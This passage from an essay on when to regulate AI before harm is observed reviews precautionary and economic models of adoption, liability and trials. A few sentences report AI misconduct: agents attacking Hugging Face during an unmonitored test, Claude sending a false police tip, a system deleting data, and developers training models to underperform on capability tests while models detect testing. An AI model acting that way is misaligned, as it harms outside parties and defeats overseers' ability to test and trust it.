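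Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids everything. For example, releasing an AI model that finds software flaws may help criminals, but withholding it may leave hospitals with flaws that their own staff could have fixed. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give an answer only because people overlook some of the risks. They tend to fear losses more than they value gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

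Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify early regulation, just as governments spend heavily to prevent terrorist attacks that are individually unlikely. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong principle partly because it requires firms to research the risks of their products. The principle does not forbid everything if firms can meet the burden of proof with good research. But whether they can depends on how much proof the regulator demands, and no firm can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause a disaster.

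Kolt rejects the precautionary principle too, and instead borrows an idea from Sunstein's later work called the maximin principle. Where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, the regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An invented example shows how it works:

| Policy | Value if the model is safe | Value if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −10,000 |
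| Release after a year of tests | 80 | −50 |

The maximin principle favours a year of tests, because a loss of 50 is better than a loss of 10,000. An ordinary comparison of averages also favours the tests if the chance $p$ that the model is dangerous satisfies

$$80(1-p) - 50p > 100(1-p) - 10{,}000p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.2\%.$$

The regulator only has to judge whether the chance of harm is above one in 500. It does not need a precise estimate, which would probably be unreliable.

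The maximin principle has a serious weakness, because it would favour the tests even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. It is also much less useful when delay could be disastrous too. A year of tests might allow a hostile state to gain a decisive military advantage, or delay a vaccine during a pandemic. Sunstein's objection then applies again, because both choices risk catastrophe. The argument from rare disasters is most convincing when the delay is short and would at worst make a useful product late.

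### Institutions take years to build

In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receives an out-of-office reply. His point is that a distant event can need attention now if preparing for it takes a long time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly recommend deliberating in calm times. Officials who have to respond to a disaster within days are unlikely to design a good agency or negotiate a careful treaty.

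Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, as Bengio and colleagues observe. At the rate of progress that AISI estimated for security tasks in February 2026, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow about 34-fold in the two years a law might take. Some existing rules base the safety duties that apply to a model on the computing power used to train it. These rules are already dated, because developers have since found that a model can also improve by using more computing power when it answers.

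Druzin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI improves itself so quickly that it goes from below human intelligence to far above it within months or even minutes. People would have almost no time to work out how to control it once this began, so they would need to do so beforehand. Druzin and colleagues add that such rapid improvement may be impossible, because each gain in intelligence could be harder to achieve than the last.

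Drug regulation shows that an existing institution can limit a danger it has not foreseen. Eguiluz and colleagues cite thalidomide, which caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped because companies already had to submit safety data before they could sell a new drug. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, was not satisfied with the data on thalidomide and kept asking for more. Nobody had written a rule about drugs that harm unborn children, but the agency had staff who could assess the evidence and the power to make the company wait.

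Aviation took longer to become safe. In 1959, soon after the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration, a passenger in the United States or Canada had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a fatal crash on each flight. In recent years the chance has been about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU. Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation with much of this decline, but aircraft also improved, and regulators learned much from investigating crashes. The figures are evidence that safety institutions need decades to mature. They are weaker evidence that these institutions can foresee accidents.

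Russell's aliens have announced that they are coming, but nobody knows which dangers AI will bring or when. A government could create an agency for the wrong danger and then find the agency hard to close. Russell's comparison makes AI seem like something that will happen to people, although people are building it and could do so more slowly. Passing laws in calm times is also politically difficult, because few voters demand protection from a disaster that has not occurred. The US Congress, for example, strengthened its drug law in 1962 only after thalidomide had caused harm abroad.

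General preparations mostly avoid the problem of choosing the wrong danger. A government can hire people who understand AI and give them legal access to new models without first deciding whether cyberattacks or biological weapons matter more. Britain founded what is now AISI in 2023, so it already had staff who could test the Astra models when they appeared. A government that began hiring in December 2026 would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

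### When the arguments justify a restriction

A duty to report an incident and a ban on releasing a model are both ways to regulate before harm is observed, but a ban needs a much stronger justification.

| Argument | What it supports by itself | What else a limit on development or release would need |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes late | Duties to test, keep records and report | Signs of a specific danger |
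| Technologies become entrenched | Research on alternatives; extra checks before steps that nobody can undo | A reason to expect serious harm from the step |
| Developers do not pay | Liability and insurance | Damage that victims could not trace or the company could not pay for |
| Rare disasters give little warning | Delay or restriction, if a catastrophe is plausible | A delay whose own worst outcome is much milder |
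| Institutions take years to build | Trained staff, legal powers and emergency plans | A danger those staff have identified |

The arguments that evidence arrives late and that institutions act slowly therefore support only gathering information and preparing. Only the argument from rare disasters could justify a restriction when no harm has been observed and liability has not failed, and it needs more than a vague possibility of catastrophe. The entrenchment and cost arguments fall in between, because they can justify a restriction once there is reason to expect serious harm.

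A restriction is easiest to defend when several of the arguments apply to the same decision. Suppose tests show that a new model can break into well-protected networks, and its developer wants to publish the weights. The tests identify a specific danger, publication is irreversible, and victims of an attack could probably never collect enough from the developer to cover their losses. Delaying publication by a few months would set researchers and businesses back somewhat, but they could use the model later. A government could reasonably require that delay even if no one had yet used the model in an attack.

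The case is much weaker for a chatbot that gives slanted voting advice. Requiring developers to allow audits would deal with most of the problem, since they can correct any slant that auditors find. A government that could restrict chatbots because of their politics would also have a new way to silence its critics. The case is harder to judge for AI that replaces soldiers and officials. The danger is political, but citizens might be unable to reverse it, so it may justify limits on how governments use AI.

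American states have seldom considered such limits. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US states' policy reports on AI, found that the reports often treated the technology as unavoidable and discussed only how to manage its risks. They rarely discussed slowing or refusing its adoption. The study describes a precautionary alternative in which a technology's promoters must show that its benefits justify its spread. Developers of a general-purpose model would find this difficult even if the model were safe, because many of its benefits, like many of its harms, become clear only when people use it.

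## Economic models of when to regulate

If some of AI's harms become clear only when people use it, a government that restricts AI for safety may also delay finding out whether it is dangerous. In 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a pause is more useful if people can learn about the dangers during it. Economists have built mathematical models to work out when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks. These models cannot measure how dangerous AI is, but they show which assumptions lead to which policy.

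### Why adoption should be gradual

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, such as schools and banks. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come. Their main results rest on four assumptions:

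- A disaster does more damage in a sector than the new technology produces there.
- The damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality.
- Some sectors cannot switch back after a disaster. Secondary schools, for example, may be unable to get rid of language models even if these turn out to harm learning.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology.

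The third assumption is that adoption is irreversible, meaning people cannot scale back their use of the technology once they discover harm. If adoption were reversible, every sector could try the technology at once and drop it if something went wrong.

Let $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ be the quality of the new and old technologies, $g_N$ and $g_O$ their yearly growth rates, and $r$ the rate at which society discounts the future. Let $m$ be the chance that a disaster will ever come, $\lambda$ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and $\eta$ the chance that a sector gets stuck. Damage is $d$ times what the sector produces. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

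$$Q_N - Q_O > m\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O} + \frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{r-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck, which is the old output the sector can no longer return to plus the damage in excess of its new output. The factors in front of the bracket give the risk of getting stuck at any moment.

Each year without a disaster lowers $m$, the probability that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, $m$ starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, $m$ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The new technology's lead also grows, so every sector eventually switches to it, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

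In the same example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, society discounts the future at 4%, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors get stuck. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | If it grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
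| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

These dates are too uncertain to use as a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters as well. The share of sectors that get stuck is also an assumption. If only a tenth got stuck, recommended adoption under the same formula would be 78% after 20 years at the slower growth rate, instead of 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such numbers are.

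### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

From year 30 on, the table recommends less use of the technology that improves faster. This seems odd at first, since people usually have more reason to adopt a better technology.

The reason is that damage in a stuck sector grows every year. A yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at rate $g$ has a present value of $1/(r-g)$. This is about 71 if the technology grows by 2.6% a year but 500 if it grows by 3.8%, so the loss from getting stuck is seven times as large. The faster technology also brings larger benefits, but a short delay reduces their total value only slightly because most of them lie far in the future. Its quicker lead over the old technology outweighs this larger loss only in the early years, which is why the table shows slightly higher recommended use in year 20.

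The result holds only if damage is large and proportional to the technology's quality. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for more adoption when damage is smaller than a sector's output. Their online appendix shows that the same is true if damage stays fixed as the technology improves. They think many of AI's suspected dangers grow with its abilities, since a model that writes better can also write better disinformation.

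Cyberattacks fit this assumption well. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into a few months earlier. Persuasion fits less well, because larger models changed opinions only slightly more than smaller ones did. Slanted voting advice may not fit at all, since a better model could well give more balanced advice. Faster progress is therefore a reason for more caution about hacking, but not necessarily about every political use of AI.

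Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can become the better choice if regulation or something else prevents misuse. An effective safeguard would then both reduce harm and let people have the benefits sooner.

### Why one rule for every sector is not enough

Firms tend to adopt the technology too early, because they count only the damage they bear themselves. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, firms bear the square root of the damage to society. If a disaster would do damage of 4, they act as if it would do 2. At the slower growth rate, they switch around year 29 instead of year 40.

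A tax equal to the damage that firms ignore would correct this, but it would have to differ between sectors. Suppose a disaster would do 5 units of damage if social media companies had adopted the technology and 2 if warehouses had. The social media companies would bear only 1 of their 5 units, while the warehouses would bear 1.5 of their 2. It would be better for society if the warehouses adopted first, but the social media companies adopt first because they have less to lose. A single tax would delay both without changing their order, so a tax high enough to hold back the social media companies until the danger had passed would hold back the warehouses even longer.

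Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting the less dangerous sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology and making the others wait until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation if every firm bears less than the full damage it causes. Adding a tax generally improves the outcome further.

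A rule that sets dates by sector requires the regulator to know roughly which sectors are dangerous. That may be realistic for schools and power stations. But the same general-purpose model can serve a warehouse and a social media company, so the rule has to bind the businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. It also does nothing about criminals, who would ignore it.

### Learning by use and laboratory learning

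Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay partly because they assume that people can learn about AI's dangers without using it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows how much the case for delay depends on this assumption. Gans distinguishes laboratory learning, where people find out through time and testing whether a technology is harmful, from learning by use, where only deployment reveals the harm.

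Laboratory tests work best when people behave much the same outside the laboratory, which may not be true in schools. AI makes students' work harder to assess, which could make students less motivated, but over the years it could also give them more personal teaching. A short test might detect only the first effect, and so delay a technology that does more good than harm. A test can also miss harm, for example if a social media algorithm seems safe at first but changes how people behave once everyone uses it.

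Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a government chooses the level of use, $x$, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each unit of use brings a benefit $b$ per period. With probability $m$ the technology is harmful, and each unit then also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. If the technology is harmful, the chance that first-period use reveals this is also $x$. The second period counts $D$ times as much as the first.

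If no warning appears, harm becomes less likely. Suppose it is then unlikely enough for full use in the second period to be worthwhile. If adoption is reversible, the government stops all use after a warning, and the expected value of its choice is

$$V_{\text{rev}}(x) = x(b-md) + D\big[(1-mx)\,b - m(1-x)\,d\big].$$

The first term is the average result in the first period. In the bracket, $1-mx$ is the probability that no warning appears, in which case everyone gets the benefit. The probability that the technology is harmful and nobody has noticed is $m(1-x)$, in which case full use does damage $d$.

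If adoption is irreversible, a warning comes too late for those who already use the technology. With probability $mx$, a share $x$ of possible use continues at a loss of $d-b$ per unit:

$$V_{\text{irr}}(x) = V_{\text{rev}}(x) - D\,m\,x^2(d-b).$$

With laboratory learning, the chance of detecting harm is a fixed number $\ell$ instead of $x$. If adoption is irreversible, the value is

$$V_{\text{lab}}(x) = x(b-md) + D\big[(1-m\ell)\,b - m(1-\ell)\,d - m\ell x(d-b)\big].$$

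### A worked example

Let the benefit be 1, the damage 3, the probability of harm 30% and $D = 0.9$, and let the laboratory detect half of all harmful technologies. The formulas become

$$V_{\text{rev}} = 0.09 + 0.64x, \quad V_{\text{irr}} = 0.09 + 0.64x - 0.54x^2, \quad V_{\text{lab}} = 0.36 - 0.17x.$$

| How people learn, and whether they can stop | Value of no use at first | Value of full use at first | Best first-period use | Its value |
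|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use, reversible | 0.09 | 0.73 | Full | 0.73 |
| By use, irreversible | 0.09 | 0.19 | About 59% | 0.28 |
| In the laboratory, irreversible | 0.36 | 0.19 | None | 0.36 |

The technology, its dangers and the odds are the same in every row, yet the best policy ranges from full use to none. When people learn by using the technology and can stop, more use brings more benefit and more information. When they cannot stop, each extra user adds information but may also get stuck, and the two effects balance at $x = 0.64/1.08 \approx 0.59$. When a laboratory provides the information, early use adds none and only increases the number of people who may get stuck.

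A more pessimistic government might put the probability of harm at 40%. Full use would then lose 0.2 on average in the first period. If adoption is reversible, full use is nevertheless the best choice, because its total value is

$$-0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.34.$$

The government in effect pays 0.2 to find out whether the technology is safe. This stops being worthwhile only when

$$m > \frac{(1+D)\,b}{d+Db} = \frac{1.9}{3.9} \approx 49\%.$$

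If adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 40%, the best choice is not to use the technology at all. The best partial level of use, about 36%, would have a value of −0.09, compared with zero for never using it. In general, full use is best when the probability of harm is below about 21%, partial use is best from there up to about 37.5%, and no use is best above that. When the probability is between 33% and 37.5%, the technology does more harm than good on average, but it is still worth starting with 40% to 50% use in order to learn.

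Some formulas in the review draft, Gans (2024), give different answers from the value equations above. The draft has $d - Db$ where $d + Db$ is correct, an error that would move the 49% limit to about 90%. For irreversible adoption in the first example, it gives 77% use instead of 59%. It also recommends partial use at a 40% probability of harm, because it does not compare partial use with no use. These errors change the numbers but do not affect the main argument.

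Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about facts. If laboratories can find the dangers and adoption is hard to reverse, both models support delaying adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, concludes that "the case for a pause is a case for learning" while the pause lasts.

### Small trials, late warnings and lasting damage

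Waiting for a laboratory to test a technology can be worthwhile even if the laboratory misses most harmful technologies. If adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 30%, a laboratory that detects 35% of harmful technologies does as well as the best level of use.

A limited trial could do better than either. Suppose a trial with 10% of users has an 80% chance of revealing harm because researchers watch those users closely. With the same numbers, its value is about 0.49, compared with 0.28 for learning through ordinary use and 0.36 for the laboratory. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Companies sometimes run such trials voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, an arrangement that could reveal risks before a wider release.

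The case for rapid use is weaker if people do not notice harm. Gans assumes that full use always reveals it. If full use revealed the harm in only half of harmful technologies, the value of full use at a 40% probability of harm would fall from 0.34 to −0.02, even if adoption were reversible, and the government should not allow it. Harm to politics could go unnoticed, since a slanted chatbot could shift an election by a few tenths of a point, too little for anyone to detect in the result.

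Stopping use may also fail to stop the damage, so "reversible" has to mean more than that a company can switch its model off. People may keep dying from a biological weapon after a company withdraws the model that helped someone make it. If the damage in the first example continued through the second period even after all use had stopped, full use would be worth −0.08 instead of 0.73, and the best level of use would fall to about 40%.

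Learning about AI in the laboratory can itself cause harm, which the models leave out. In Gans's model, its only drawback is the time it takes. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Claude sent the false police tip while carrying out example tasks for Anthropic. Waiting for laboratory results therefore protects the public only if laboratories can contain the systems they test.

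### When to improve a harmful technology

Governments can also influence which kinds of AI get developed. Gans's first paper recommends funding several kinds, so that people have an alternative if the leading one turns out to be harmful. The second, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds cases where most researchers should work on the leading technology even though it is harmful.

In that model, researchers can follow two technological paths, A and B. Each successful round of research adds 1 to a path's quality, and a harmful path does damage of, say, 1.5. Suppose A has advanced once and is known to be harmful. Its quality of 1 is less than the damage, so nobody should use it. B has not advanced yet, and nobody knows whether it is harmful.

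If A advances again, its quality rises to 2 and its net value to 0.5. If B advances instead, its quality is 1, and with a 40% probability of harm its expected net value is

$$1 - 0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.4.$$

More than half of the researchers should then work on A, which Gans calls doubling down. If B had a 20% probability of harm, an advance would be worth 0.7, and most researchers should work on B. The dividing line is a probability of one third. The same choice can arise with a medicine that has a serious side effect, since making it more effective may be better than starting again with a medicine whose side effects nobody knows.

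Companies may still not get the balance right by themselves. Gans finds that researchers tend to crowd into the leading path because each considers the average chance of success there and ignores how little one more researcher adds.

The case for doubling down also depends on damage staying at 1.5 while quality rises. If damage grew in proportion to quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a second advance would turn A's net loss of 0.5 into a loss of 1. The argument might apply to a medical chatbot that wastes some of its users' time but gives better advice with every version. It is much less convincing for a model that is dangerous because it can hack, since further progress would probably make it better at hacking.

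### Why liability often beats a ban

Gans uses the same model to compare four policies: a ban on research, a ban on use, a tax and liability. A ban on research into A is always worse than a ban on its use, because it prevents improvements while leaving people free to use the harmful version they already have.

A ban on using A stops that damage, but it also removes any reason to improve A. With a tax of 1.5 instead, nobody would use A at a quality of 1, but people would use it at a quality of 2, when it is worth having despite the damage. The tax therefore does at least as well as the ban.

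Liability does at least as well as the tax because it also covers B. Gans assumes that a government can tax only a technology it knows to be harmful, so users of B pay no tax even if B has a 40% probability of harm. Under liability, users and the developer expect to pay if harm occurs. Gans limits the payment to what the technology is worth, which is 1 in this case, so they expect to pay 0.4. This is less than the expected damage of 0.6 but better than no payment.

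Two features of this comparison limit its usefulness to a government considering pre-emptive regulation. First, the bans apply only to a technology that has already proved harmful. Gans calls them "ex ante" because the government imposes them before the next round of research. The model hardly covers bans imposed before anyone has observed harm. Gans mentions one such case, in which the government bans B as a precaution after A has proved safe, and accepts that this may be worthwhile if harm from B is likely or large.

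Second, the tax does worse partly because Gans does not allow the government to tax suspected harm. Without that limit, a tax equal to the expected damage can produce the best outcome in the model. The limit may be politically realistic, but governments regulate on suspicion in other fields, for example by requiring tests of new drugs.

Gans also restricts the main results to technologies that would do moderate damage. If a technology would do more damage than two rounds of research could make up for, nobody should use it once its harm is known, and the case for a ban is stronger.

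### Harm too large to pay for

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the company can pay. Raising the penalty would not help, because the company could not pay more.

Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, find that for ordinary losses, a well-designed liability rule can lead companies to give AI the right amount of autonomy and do the right amount of research on general risks. Charging companies more than the actual damage may help. But when research could specifically reduce the risk of an extreme disaster, liability cannot bring about the best outcome, and regulation that limits the risk can do better.

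Some proposals try to extend liability to larger disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. The plan is based on the American system in which insurers cover the debts of a failed competitor. Joint liability would give companies a reason to monitor one another, as an article in Lawfare argues. But if five companies were worth $10 billion each, together they could pay at most $50 billion of a trillion-dollar loss. A careful company might also take less care if it had to pay for a careless one.

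AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and the money then pays for the damage. They would presumably demand more interest from a company with poor safeguards, which would give the company a reason to improve them before any harm occurs. But to set the rate, investors would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

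### Harm that is hard to trace

If victims can trace only one case in five to the company responsible, a court could in principle charge it five times the damage in that case. The company would then pay the full cost on average. But the larger penalty is more likely to exceed what the company can pay.

Victims who know which company to sue may still be unable to show that it was at fault. The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) argues that the evidence about design and safety choices is held by a few companies. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes strict liability for the most powerful AI, so that a developer would have to pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless. Someone would still have to connect the damage to a particular model, which is fairly easy when a chatbot's conversation with the victim survives but much harder when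 a criminal has used an open-weight model on a private computer.

Suing is sometimes impossible or pointless. A small group that publishes a model may have no money, or may live in a country whose courts will not act. A nuclear war or a successful coup might leave no working court at all. For political harm, a court would also struggle to decide how much each voter had lost because a chatbot gave slanted advice.

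### When developers are more optimistic than the public

Liability can fail even if a company is rich and easy to identify. Suppose a release would earn the company 5 but might do 100 in damage to other people. The company puts the chance of damage at 1%, and the government puts it at 10%. Under full liability, the company expects to pay 1, so it goes ahead. By the government's estimate, the expected damage is 10, twice what the company would earn.

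*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models regulation when developers and the public may disagree about the risks of AI. In the model, liability produces the best outcome if the two groups agree, but fails if developers are more optimistic. A tax based on the government's own estimate of the risks can stop a bad release, but it cannot make every developer test on the right number of people. An optimistic developer expects less harm from a trial, so it tries the system on too many users. To correct this, the government would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which developers would have a reason to misreport.

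The best policy in the model has two stages. If the government is sufficiently uncertain about a system's effects on society, it limits the first release to a certain number of users. It then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or require the developer to withdraw the system. If there is little uncertainty about a system, it goes straight to full release. If a release is irreversible, a trial on real users serves no purpose in the model, and the government either allows or forbids the release.

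Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the public's beliefs, so their result favours the government whenever it disagrees with a developer. If the developer knows more and is right, the same policy blocks a useful product. They accept that liability works well when developers have much better information and courts can enforce payment. They also assume that the regulator acts in the public interest, but warn that large companies might influence a real one. Their argument is strongest when a trial can settle the disagreement, since both sides then learn something before the full release.

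### Matching the models to the harms

No single model fits all the ways in which AI can damage security and politics.

| Harm | Can people undo it by stopping use? | Can tests reveal it before release? | Can liability reach someone able to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with a model on a company's servers | Partly | Largely | Sometimes |
| Cyberattacks with an open-weight model | No | Largely | Rarely |
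| Biological weapons | No | Partly | Not for most of the damage |
| Accidents with AI agents | Usually | Partly, with some danger | Often, if developers disclose |
| Slanted chatbots and feeds | Partly | Effects on individuals, yes; on society, hardly | Rarely |
| AI that makes a nuclear attack more likely | No | Only in simulations | No |
| Citizens' loss of bargaining power | Perhaps not | No | No |

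Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions best fit open-weight models with strong hacking skills. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, the damage grows with the model's ability, and AISI's tests can reveal much of that ability in advance. Delaying publication allows time for testing and for defenders to prepare. But the delays in their example come from assumptions about whole sectors of the economy and do not show how many months a developer should wait.

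Gans's case for rapid use fits ordinary office agents better. A business can usually stop using an agent that deletes files, and the developer can often pay for the damage. Liability should work fairly well for these agents if developers also have to report incidents, since victims may not know which model caused the harm. Liability works less well for a test that could lead to an attack on many outside companies, because the damage could spread before anyone noticed.

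A limited trial suits a new chatbot feature that might affect users' political views. Researchers can compare users who have the feature with users who do not, as they did in experiments that switched X's algorithm on and off. But like those experiments, a trial would miss effects on politics as a whole, so the government would still need audits after release. Some of the feature's effects may also remain after it is removed, as some effects of X's algorithm did after it was switched off.

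For biological and nuclear dangers, learning by use is unacceptable because the first clear warning could be the catastrophe itself. Tests and simulations can help, but if their results are weak, a government knows little more than it did before. It then has to compare the worst outcome of waiting with the worst outcome of going ahead, and neither Gans's model nor Acemoglu and Lensman's helps much with that comparison.

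With the gradual loss of citizens' influence, society learns about the harm by using AI, and adoption may be irreversible. Under those conditions, the best policy in the worked example was partial use at a 30% probability of harm and no use at 40%, so a small disagreement about the danger could determine whether AI is used at all. Making adoption reversible would help more than settling that disagreement with a perfect laboratory test. At a 30% probability of harm, reversibility raises the value from 0.28 to 0.73, while the test would raise it to 0.63. For example, a tax office or an army that automates its work could keep enough trained people to take the work back.

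## Objections to early regulation

Critics of pre-emptive regulation object that its costs begin at once, while its benefits may never come. For example, a tax office that keeps people trained to take work back from AI has to pay them every year, even if nothing goes wrong. Critics also argue that early rules tend to address the wrong danger, and that some would do more damage to politics than AI does. These objections are much stronger against some rules than others.

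### Unreliable estimates of risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to justify restrictions. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of how many houses have burned down and how many have not, but there are no such records of civilisations that developed advanced AI.

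It is also hard to know whose estimates to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster this decade at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If no disaster happens, both can reasonably claim to have been right, because the first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that "the state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs" if reasonable people can reject those beliefs. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without knowing the exact risks, though Tokson concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

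Tokson also thinks the estimates are better founded than they look. In a typical extinction scenario, people build AI more capable than themselves, it turns out not to share their goals, and it displaces them. Each step has partial precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, one system meant to sort data learned to delete it instead, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step and multiply the results.

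Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps increases the uncertainty. If each is between 20% and 80%, the product is between 0.8% and 51%. Some of the precedents are also loose, since people train and test AI systems but not the rats that invade an island. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

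Some decisions are the same anywhere in the range of 0.8% to 51%. In the earlier comparison, testing a model for a year was better than releasing it at once whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.2%, so testing is better even at the low end of the range. If a long ban were justified only above 10%, the case for it would depend on which forecaster was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against burdensome restrictions that rest on extinction estimates alone. It is much weaker against rules on hacking ability, which AISI can measure.

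### Rules that aim at the wrong target

In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that legislatures tend to write laws for the kind of AI they can see, and that developers may have moved on by the time the laws apply. He compares this to Singapore, which Britain fortified against an attack from the sea, but which the Japanese army attacked overland in 1942. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used computing power to decide which models it covered. Leicht thinks it would already have struggled to identify the leading models a year later.

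Leicht doubts that a government can see such changes coming. Tracking where companies send their chips helps little, because the same chips can train a model or run it. Effects on jobs or economic growth are a more reliable sign, but a new method could raise AI's abilities long before those effects appear. This is a problem for people who want to wait as well as for those who want to act, because a government that waits may still not see what to regulate in time.

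The policy analyst Dean Ball was more confident about waiting. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay from 2024, he opposed SB 1047 as premature and warned against the precedent of regulating new technologies for almost entirely speculative risks. Ball argued that anyone who thinks waiting is too dangerous has to believe all of the following:

- AI will leap from causing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
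- Nobody will control the dangerous models, because their developers publish them or guard them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
- Governments will do nothing while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of the three, and something like it has since happened in hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest test network, but its successors did a few months later, and no catastrophe has followed.

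Ball's confidence in developers has held up less well. He expected companies that keep their models on their own servers to notice and stop malicious use. In July 2026, OpenAI tested powerful models without its usual monitors, and its agents attacked Hugging Face. Criminals have also used cheap open models and bought access from illegal resellers.

Ball may still be right that governments would react quickly to a clear danger. He points to the pandemic, when the US government took radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks. But a government that waits for good evidence and then has to act within weeks may adopt a cruder rule than the one it rejected as premature.

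Some people oppose early regulation because they fear the rules will be bad. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser accept that regulators often worry about the wrong thing. When steam trains were new, authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the more serious danger of exploding boilers. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that people can change a rule once they know more, so a government does not have to choose between a permanent mistake and doing nothing.

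Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, even when new evidence suggests a change. Rules can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. The European Commission announced changes to the EU's AI Act before the law had fully come into force, and observers attributed the decision partly to pressure from the Trump administration. A legislature could give a rule an expiry date, so that supporters must justify keeping it. This would give companies a reason to lobby against renewal, but it would at least remove forgotten rules.

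Another way to avoid regulating the wrong thing is a conditional commitment, a rule passed now that applies only once a model shows a stated capability. Leicht thinks such rules work better in theory than in practice. Companies cannot tell when a rule with a vague condition applies, and if the condition is a specific test, a developer can escape the rule by training a model to do badly on it. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect for years. Secret tests run by a government institute would be harder to cheat, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

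Leicht still supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and outside testing, because they are useful whatever kind of AI comes next. He also opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. His objection applies to broad restrictions that depend on technical details, and the evidence since 2024 mostly supports him on those.

### Lost innovation

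A rule can prevent harm and still leave people worse off if it also prevents useful inventions. The loss is easy to overlook, because nobody knows which products would have existed. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) measured a loss of this kind in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*

Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek failed, and the company went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suppliers' legal risk rose. Implant patenting fell by about 35% relative to the other devices, but patenting of the materials themselves did not fall significantly.

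The risk of lawsuits can lead a supplier to stop selling even when the product is very valuable. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from implant makers and expects lawsuits to cost it $3 million. It will stop selling to them even if the implants are worth $50 million a year to patients, because it receives almost none of that value.

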